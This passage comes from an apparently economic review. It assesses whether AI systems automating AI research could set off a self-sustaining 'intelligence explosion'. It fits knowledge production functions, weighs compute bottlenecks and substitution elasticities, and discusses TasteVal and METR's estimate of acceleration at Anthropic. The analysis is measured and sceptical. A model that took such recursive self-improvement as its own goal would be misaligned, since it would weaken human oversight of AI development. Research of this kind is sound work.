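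Patents per dollar could have risen because firms became more willing to patent. Fort and colleagues reply that if firms had been patenting worse inventions, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened. That is reasonable, but a correlation within firms could hold steady for other reasons, and the text-based measure of breakthroughs is sensitive to how much a field patents. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period. The two studies' findings also conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues accept that growth now takes more research.

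TFP is an imperfect measure of ideas. It can rise without new technology when workers move to better-run firms, and it can miss inventions. *R&D and Growth* (2007) presents a model in which research raises growth by improving machines and other capital goods. If a new machine does twice the work and statisticians count it as twice as much capital, its users' output rises but their TFP does not. The link between knowledge and TFP could then be weak even if research were the main source of growth. However, GDP per person includes these gains, and its growth has also been roughly stable or falling while research effort has increased enormously.

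Replacing TFP with patents can create the opposite error. *R&D and Growth* also shows that patent data may bias estimates of the knowledge production function. Suppose two countries do the same research, but one has always patented twice as large a share of its inventions. Its new and accumulated patents are both double the other country's. A regression of new patents on accumulated patents would estimate an elasticity of 1 for existing knowledge, even if that knowledge had no effect on new discoveries. If the elasticity for researchers is 0.5, the two elasticities sum to 1.5, so research appears to have strongly increasing returns.

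### Has research effort grown as much as it seems?

If researchers' average ability has roughly halved since 1960, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, effective research effort grew only about half as much as spending divided by wages. This would explain only part of the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, and correcting for the decline in ability would still leave a fall by a factor of about 4.

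Researchers may also lack equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) added R&D capital to a knowledge production function for the United States for 1968–2019 and estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and capital of 0.7 to 0.8. This makes them complements, so adding researchers without enough equipment brings smaller gains. They found that the productivity of R&D labour had risen by about 1% a year, and attributed the apparent decline in research productivity to a scarcity of R&D capital. But they measured output by patent applications, so part of their disagreement with Bloom and colleagues comes from how output is measured rather than from the inputs.

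It can also be hard to decide which research to count as an input. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but that price depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a matching research series. They kept the cases where the match seemed most reliable. This makes each case more credible, but the selected fields may not represent research in general.

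### Why one firm's return is not the field's

A firm-level elasticity measures how a firm's output responds when it does more research and the others don't. Suppose ten equal firms compete for 100 possible inventions a year, and each gets a share proportional to its R&D. A firm that doubles its budget raises its share from 1/10 to 2/11 and gets about 18 inventions instead of 10, an elasticity of about 0.9. If all ten firms double their budgets, they still make 100 inventions in total, so the field's elasticity is zero. The extra research only duplicates work or takes inventions from competitors.

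Spillovers can instead make the field's elasticity higher than the firm's. Suppose a firm's inventions have an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to its own R&D and 0.3 with respect to other firms' R&D. A firm that doubles its R&D then gets 41% more inventions if other firms' R&D stays the same, and 74% more if they all double theirs too. The firm-level elasticity is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the field's elasticity.

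Firm-level regressions can also miss a decline in research productivity over time. If every firm gets 5% fewer patents per dollar each year, a separate constant for each year absorbs the whole decline and leaves the elasticity unchanged. Fort and colleagues therefore also examined these constants, using five-year periods, and found a significant long-run decline in only two of 18 specifications.

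Research productivity can fall even if the elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital stays constant. With an elasticity of 0.08, R&D capital that grows by 5% a year adds 0.4% to output each year. To sustain this, research spending must also grow by 5% a year, so research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by about 5% a year. If spending stopped growing, it would eventually only replace depreciated capital and would no longer add to growth.

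Firm-level and national returns to R&D may have moved in opposite directions. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the elasticity and the marginal return rose sharply in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, while national productivity growth stagnated. They also found signs of faster obsolescence and growing technological rivalry. A firm may thus gain more from its own research while losing more of the gains from its earlier research. Fort and colleagues suggest that weaker spillovers could also explain part of the slowdown, although Lucking and colleagues found no clear trend in spillovers between 1985 and 2015.

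## How production functions have been fitted to AI research

If AI systems did AI research, each improvement would strengthen the workforce that makes the next one. Progress might then speed up by itself, or it might slow down because the remaining problems get harder or because experiments need more computing power ("compute") than laboratories have. Researchers have fitted knowledge production functions to AI research mainly to find out which outcome is more likely.

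Studies that fit production functions to AI research usually measure output by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's best model with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The inputs are researchers and research compute, meaning the compute that laboratories use for experiments rather than for training a finished model or serving customers.

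Most of this work uses Jones's equation, in which algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where I is research effort. When A grows at a steady rate, the return to research effort, r, is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, which equals λ/β. If AI does all the research, and doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, then research effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, provided that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't limit research.

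### Estimating the return to research effort

Erdil and colleagues compared four ways to estimate r. The simplest is to divide the two growth rates. A linear regression can estimate λ and β separately, but it uses the logarithm of A's growth rate, so it fails if A ever stops rising. Maximum likelihood adds random variation to the equation and finds the parameters that make the observed data most probable. It can handle setbacks and sudden jumps but needs a long series. A Bayesian estimate starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using whatever data exist, even a single growth rate.

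The best series came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues converted its chess ratings into algorithmic efficiency and used the number of tests per day as research effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ because dividing growth rates works only when growth is steady. With an r of 0.83, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so efficiency growth would eventually have to slow from 55%.

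For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They made Bayesian estimates, measuring research effort by the number of people publishing on each subject:

| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
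| SAT solvers (which check whether logical conditions are compatible) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All the medians are above 1, but three of the four intervals include 1. The intervals also depend on the equation being right, and a single growth rate isn't enough to test that.

Erdil and colleagues emphasized the data more than the choice of estimator. For a chess engine, research effort could mean work on the leading engines or on all game-playing programs. The narrow measure often grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and this faster growth lowers the estimate of r. Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to define, since a new method may save far more compute on large problems than on small ones. They also had no instrumental variable for research effort, so periods of easy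 progress on Stockfish may have attracted more testing.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the same Bayesian method for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, with published papers as the input. Its central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lay entirely above 1. However, papers on language models may be a poor measure of the research behind these models, because many of the models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision.

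Ho and Whitfill therefore also calibrated r, which means inserting known growth rates into a formula instead of fitting an equation to data. They used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled. They put compute at two-thirds of research costs. In logarithms, this gives

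r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This r applies when researchers and compute grow together. If research effort is compute^0.67 × researchers^0.33, and AI provides more researchers while compute stays fixed, doubling the researchers raises effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divided all their estimates of r by three, which put every central estimate below 1.

Two other reports, both from Forethought, are less independent than they may appear because they draw heavily on estimates cited as "Besiroglu et al. (2024)", apparently the study by Erdil and colleagues. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes ranges for the parameters and simulates the outcome.

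### Can researchers replace compute?

Dividing r by three assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, is exactly 1. A more general formula allows other values:

research effort = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case where ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold (2^5 = 32 with the equal weights above). The limit would be 2 at σ = 0.5, and there would be no limit above σ = 1. Davidson assumes the value of −0.2, and quotes Epoch AI, a research organisation, as saying it knows of no good estimate.

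Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. A firm that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls by 1% and compute per employee rises by 2%, σ is about 2.

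They estimated this relationship in two ways. In the compute specification, researchers work with raw compute, whose price has fallen sharply. In the frontier-experiments specification, they need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The number of such experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, so each one becomes more expensive as models grow. The regression for this specification therefore adds training compute as a control. Both include a constant for each firm, except in the DeepMind-only sample. The estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets, were:

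| Sample or method | Compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An estimate of 2.58 would mean that researchers can readily replace compute. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but with adjusted prices even the compute specification gives a σ below 1.

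### What the regression can learn from imputed compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every firm in every year. The compute specification therefore measures how *training* compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper. Laboratories may have trained larger models mainly because larger models worked better, in which case the estimate of 2.58 exaggerates the response to prices.

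The assumption has a stranger effect in the frontier-experiments specification. Let K be training compute, H the number of employees and p the wage divided by the price of compute. Research compute is K/3, so the regression is

log(K/3) − log H = a + σ log p + b log K

Training compute is on both sides. Rearranging gives

log H = −(a + log 3) − σ log p + (1 − b) log K

Ordinary least squares gives exactly the same σ for both equations, and the second contains no research compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training compute, firms had about 0.1% more employees when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute. The regression's R-squared of 0.98 is also unimpressive, because much of the variation it explains comes from using training compute to predict itself.

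The fixed ratio also implies that every firm could run the same number of frontier experiments each year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Suppose a firm's training compute rises 100-fold, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and its staff triples. Each frontier experiment is then ten times as expensive relative to wages. If research compute also rises 100-fold, as the fixed ratio assumes, experiments per employee fall to a third and the model implies σ = log 3/log 10 = 0.48. If research compute instead rises 300-fold, experiments per employee do not change and σ is zero. If it rises 33-fold, σ is 0.95.

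The constant would absorb any error in the level of the ratio that was the same every year. But the level looks doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, whereas a ratio of one to three implies 25%. The two sources may define training differently, but such a large gap gives little confidence that the ratio held steady for a decade.

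Whitfill and Wu argue that the compute specification may also be wrong. If it were correct, they say, adding training compute as a control should not have changed σ. But the imputed data weaken this test, because any random variation in training compute appears in both the outcome and the control. That could change σ even if the original specification were correct.

They acknowledge other limits. The headcounts include people who do no research, many of the wages are guesses, and firms may change their hiring and spending for reasons that also affect wages. The model also assumes that all researchers are equally able and that firms can adjust both inputs freely. A laboratory that can't hire quickly enough will use more compute per employee than the model would predict from prices alone.

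Better algorithms might also make experiments cheaper. If compute per employee rises 100-fold while compute becomes six times cheaper relative to wages, σ appears to be 2.6. But if algorithms also let each unit of compute do ten times as much, effective compute per employee has risen 1,000-fold and effective compute has become 60 times cheaper relative to wages, so σ is only 1.7.

This possibility matters even more after automation. If doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, research effort doubles whatever σ is. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, even when researchers and compute are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments specification excludes this possibility because better algorithms improve training and experiments in the same proportion. A laboratory could still reduce the compute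 its experiments need by holding its frontier models at a fixed level of ability for a while.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They calibrate a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more people or compute. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- **The return to research effort.** They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. Research staff and experimental compute each roughly triple too, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.
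- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** They have almost no evidence for this number, so they work out how large it would have to be.
- **The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

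The missing number must therefore exceed 1/6.5 = 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%, or nearer 17% with compounding. As a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the 17% threshold.

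Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and total research effort rises less than engineering speed because research also needs compute. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest improvements may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI was probably below the threshold but getting closer.

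The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. They cite estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, these imply:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
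| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the 10-fold figure, the 9% would exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly notes that some earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, and so understated the likelihood of an explosion.

The calibration also uses cost shares in place of elasticities. A laboratory that minimises its costs should gain equally from the last dollar spent on each input, so if compute takes 75% of the research budget, 1% more compute should raise research effort by 0.75%. The growth of research effort is therefore the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If a laboratory misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its beliefs rather than the actual elasticities.

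Here the weights hardly matter, because staff and experimental compute grew at similar rates. They would matter if the estimate included inference compute, which runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Including inference compute would raise the growth of research effort and lower r, but Cunningham and colleagues could not do so because no laboratory had published its spending.

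The share of R&D spending that goes to inference provides a second way to estimate the effect of better AI on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how far better AI can substitute for more AI. To reach the threshold, more than half of R&D spending would have to go to inference even at 0.3, and all of it at 0.15. This makes the condition look harder to meet than the survey does, but the range combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

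Cunningham and colleagues describe some direct evidence on what laboratories get from running AI researchers for longer. In an experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

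An acceleration could also be brief. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, algorithmic efficiency can at most double, even if that stage no longer needs any compute. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at other work.

Cunningham and colleagues want to replace guesses with estimates by having laboratories publish their algorithmic progress, their split of R&D spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also propose randomly giving some teams more researchers or more compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both.

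### When better algorithms need more compute

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's average parameters, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, rather than fitting a new function, and calculate how full automation would affect progress if nothing else limited it. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would make progress 31% faster (2^0.39 = 1.31). If efficiency initially doubled every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

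This result depends on leaving out compute. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute lowers λ to 0.47, and each doubling of efficiency would then slow progress by 31% (2^(0.47 − 1.01) = 0.69).

Chan and colleagues also argue that existing estimates of r may be too high, because compute grew rapidly throughout the period they cover. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Its gains therefore grew as compute grew, but in a standard estimate the whole gain is attributed to research. If compute stopped growing, the same research would achieve less. In the first row of the table above, for example, r would fall from 1 to 0.37 if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

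However, laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute were fixed, laboratories could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do. Past data can't show how successful that search would be.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why estimates of r could be too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and count researchers without fully allowing for their ability. Many mediocre researchers may not replace one exceptional one, so an improvement in ability could be worth more than the same proportional increase in numbers. Existing estimates also measure efficiency in training, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on efficiency in use. Nobody knows whether research has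 the same return for both.

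## Judging fitted AI research functions by the R&D record

R&D economists have already faced most of the problems in the AI estimates, and their experience helps show which ones matter. In the table, r is the return to research effort.

| Problem | Experience with R&D data | AI estimates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output measure | Patents, sales and share prices give different answers | Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency ranges from 1.5-fold to 10-fold | Can reverse the conclusion |
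| Input deflator | Matters little in a panel of firms, more in one country's history | No suitable price index exists | Can move r across 1 |
| Simultaneity | Good instruments are rare | Estimates of r use none | Serious |
| Inputs that rise together | Even hundreds of firms could not separate the trends | Staff, compute and algorithms all grew steadily | Serious if compute stops growing |
| Few firms | Samples of hundreds or thousands | Four laboratories in the main study of substitution | Serious |
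| Obsolete knowledge | Affects returns more than elasticities | Most studies ignore it | Minor for r |
| Compute counted twice | Counting researchers twice can halve the R&D elasticity | Training compute stands in for research compute | Serious |
| Ideas borrowed from rivals | Spillovers can exceed a firm's own gains | Most studies ignore them | Serious for forecasts about one laboratory |

The choice of output measure can determine whether progress seems to be accelerating. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results. Measured by how little compute a model needed to match a human expert's score, the best models' ability doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Measured by final scores in the same runs, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant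 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Deflators matter more here than in most R&D studies. Suppose a laboratory triples its spending, split equally between staff and compute, while wages rise by 10% and compute gets 30% cheaper. Its input prices fall by about 12%, so its research effort grows 3.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples, r is 0.89. With a general price index that rises by 3%, research effort appears to grow only 2.9-fold and r is 1.03. Constants for each year can't remove this error, because r compares two trends over time. Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing price index that suits AI research and suggest that laboratories construct their own.

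Simultaneity arises because a laboratory with a promising method attracts investors and can then hire more people and buy more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this when they estimated how readily researchers can replace compute. Their instrument was local pay for skilled workers, which they argue affects a laboratory's wages but not how its research works. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, where the success of AI companies may raise local pay. The instrument is also slightly weak in the frontier-experiments specification. Its F-statistic there, which measures how well it predicts the relative price of labour, is 9.9, below the usual minimum of 10.

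When inputs rise together, very different production functions can fit the same data. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI fit long-run elasticities of 0.84 for compute and zero for staff, or zero for compute and 1.32 for staff. If AI doubled the research workforce without more compute, algorithmic efficiency would eventually rise by anywhere from zero to 150%, depending on which elasticities are correct.

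Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations from four laboratories, and 11 of them came from DeepMind. With so few firms, the usual standard errors are unreliable. The standard errors they got from simulations are about twice as large, at 0.66 instead of 0.34 for the compute specification and 0.42 instead of 0.18 for the frontier experiments specification. All four laboratories were also successful. Leaving out laboratories that spent heavily and failed may make research look too productive, as it did in the study of hybrid corn.

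Obsolescence is less of a problem. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, so some knowledge loses its value as models grow. If this loss happens at a constant rate, the ratio of growth rates still gives the right r. But if r is below 1, obsolescence would make progress eventually stop instead of just slowing down.

Double counting of compute is harder to dismiss. Economists usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that training compute does not explain, so imputing research compute from training compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's data, would distort estimates of r as well as σ. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, but researchers overestimate the growth of training compute at 4.8-fold. They will then estimate that efficiency grew only 2.5-fold and research compute 4.8-fold. If compute were the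 only input, the estimate of r would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, but those chips also train finished models and serve customers.

Ignoring rivals' ideas matters most when one laboratory automates its research before the others. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency triple every year at all laboratories, so r appears to be 1. If 60% of each laboratory's gains come from ideas developed elsewhere, a laboratory that expands its research alone has an r of only 0.4. An r of 1 would apply only if all the laboratories expanded together.

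### Changing one number reverses the verdict

In their September 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself, and that it actually raises research effort by 9%. Their finding that the gain falls short depends on their assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

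The following sensitivity test is an original calculation, not theirs. It changes only that assumption, from 3-fold to 10-fold growth:

return to research effort = ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1

threshold = 1 / (2.1 × 6.5) = 7%

The estimated 9% is now above the threshold, so the acceleration would sustain itself. The two would be equal if progress were about 7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly progress across all stages of AI development, 10-fold and 3.5-fold. The lower one would put the threshold at 13%, above the estimated 9%, so whether the acceleration would sustain itself depends on which estimate is right.

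Small changes in the inputs would also reverse the new conclusion. AI would again fall short of the threshold if Claude had made Anthropic's engineers less than 3.2 times as productive, instead of the four times they reported, or if research effort had grown by more than 3.7-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a similar sensitivity with a different model, which separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. The tasks that still need humans hold back progress if only efficiency improves, while a laboratory has to spread the same compute over more tasks if only capability does.

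Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1, and they did in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and its growth rates cover different periods. The staff growth rates mostly start in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

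### How far should the R&D record count against AI forecasts?

Economists have used decades of data on thousands of firms to establish that research raises patents and productivity, and roughly by how much, but not how long the effects take, how fast returns diminish or how easily one research input can replace another. Forecasts of an AI explosion depend heavily on diminishing returns and substitution, so there is good reason to discount these forecasts.

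The forecasts also go far beyond the inputs that anyone has observed. Suppose researchers and compute have equal weights in research effort, and a laboratory gets more researchers but no more compute. The table gives the factor by which research effort grows for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution:

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
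| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

These values of σ are very hard to tell apart using data on laboratories that double or triple their staff each year, especially when compute grows at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a developer that employs thousands of them today could have enough compute to run the equivalent of millions. At that scale, the choice of σ changes the answer by a factor of more than 100.

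The kind of labour is also changing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research before 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its R&D work done by AI itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. Elasticities estimated from human researchers may not apply to a workforce that includes AI.

However, AI research is easier to study than most R&D. A new product can take years to reach the market, whereas a small training experiment can give a result within hours. Laboratories can log each experiment and score the result automatically. They could also vary inputs at random, which economists could never do with the research budgets of hundreds of manufacturers. Economists could not separate the lags in old company accounts, but that is weak evidence that laboratories could not measure them.

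This advantage is greatest for problems with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in versions of four tasks, two models' compute efficiency fell by about half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. Researchers at the frontier often have to devise their own measure of success.

Some questions also depend only on whether a value is above a threshold, such as whether the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition exceeds 1. A rough estimate is good enough for these questions only when it is far from the threshold, and the current estimates are close to it. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a product of about 0.6 with 3-fold efficiency growth and 1.2 with 10-fold growth. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is just as close to the threshold.

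### Experiments that would identify the parameters

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be the most direct test, but it would be expensive. It could give some teams more researchers, some more compute, some both and some neither. Doubling both inputs would measure the returns to overall research effort, while changing one at a time would measure substitution. The changes would need to be large, because doubling the number of researchers gives similar results for very different values of σ. A tenfold increase is hardly practical with people, but it might be with AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves during the trial, or the comparison would miss the benefits that spread between teams.

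A survey of managers would be much cheaper. But to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2, a manager would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 46% gain when the number of researchers doubles. Asking about a tenfold increase would make the difference clearer, though few managers have experienced one.

TasteVal already controls some of the inputs. In each of eight tasks, an AI model or a human expert proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. Differences in performance therefore mainly reflect how the model or expert chooses and interprets experiments. Each also gets the same 40 hours on one H100 chip, so promising early results don't lead to more compute.

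Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the benchmark. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Separating research decisions from coding apparently did not distort the results much, since Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on this scale when it only made the research decisions and 0.80 when it also did the coding.

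The study also measured how well longer thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. Still, it is direct evidence on a trade-off that Whitfill and Wu had to infer from wages and chip prices.

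TasteVal can't show whether AI progress will accelerate. Each task stands alone, so it can't measure whether past discoveries make later ones harder, and each uses a single chip, so it can't measure how much compute frontier research needs. It also gives researchers the problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a good one. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

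### What companies have disclosed

Spending data have improved but still lack the figures that a production function needs most. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has used public filings to estimate several companies' spending on R&D compute. It found that Chinese companies used most of this compute for experiments, as OpenAI did. As of September 2026, however, Cunningham and colleagues had found no time series of total R&D spending and almost no data on the cost of running AI researchers.

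Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The S-1 statement describes research output, so it cannot replace data on inputs. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.

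### Forecasts that lean on one laboratory

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their biggest single source was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

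Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. When they restricted their model to scenarios that matched the new figure, the median date for AI that could replace the best researchers was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but one of those also relied on Anthropic's data, on the automation of research tasks.

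The speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. If AI still accounts for 80%, the speed-up due to AI could be from 1.1-fold to 2.3-fold, and would be 1.3-fold with the other laboratories' models. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, but the company redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate is a good reason to take an acceleration at Anthropic seriously, but a narrow basis for dating the automation of AI research to within a few months.
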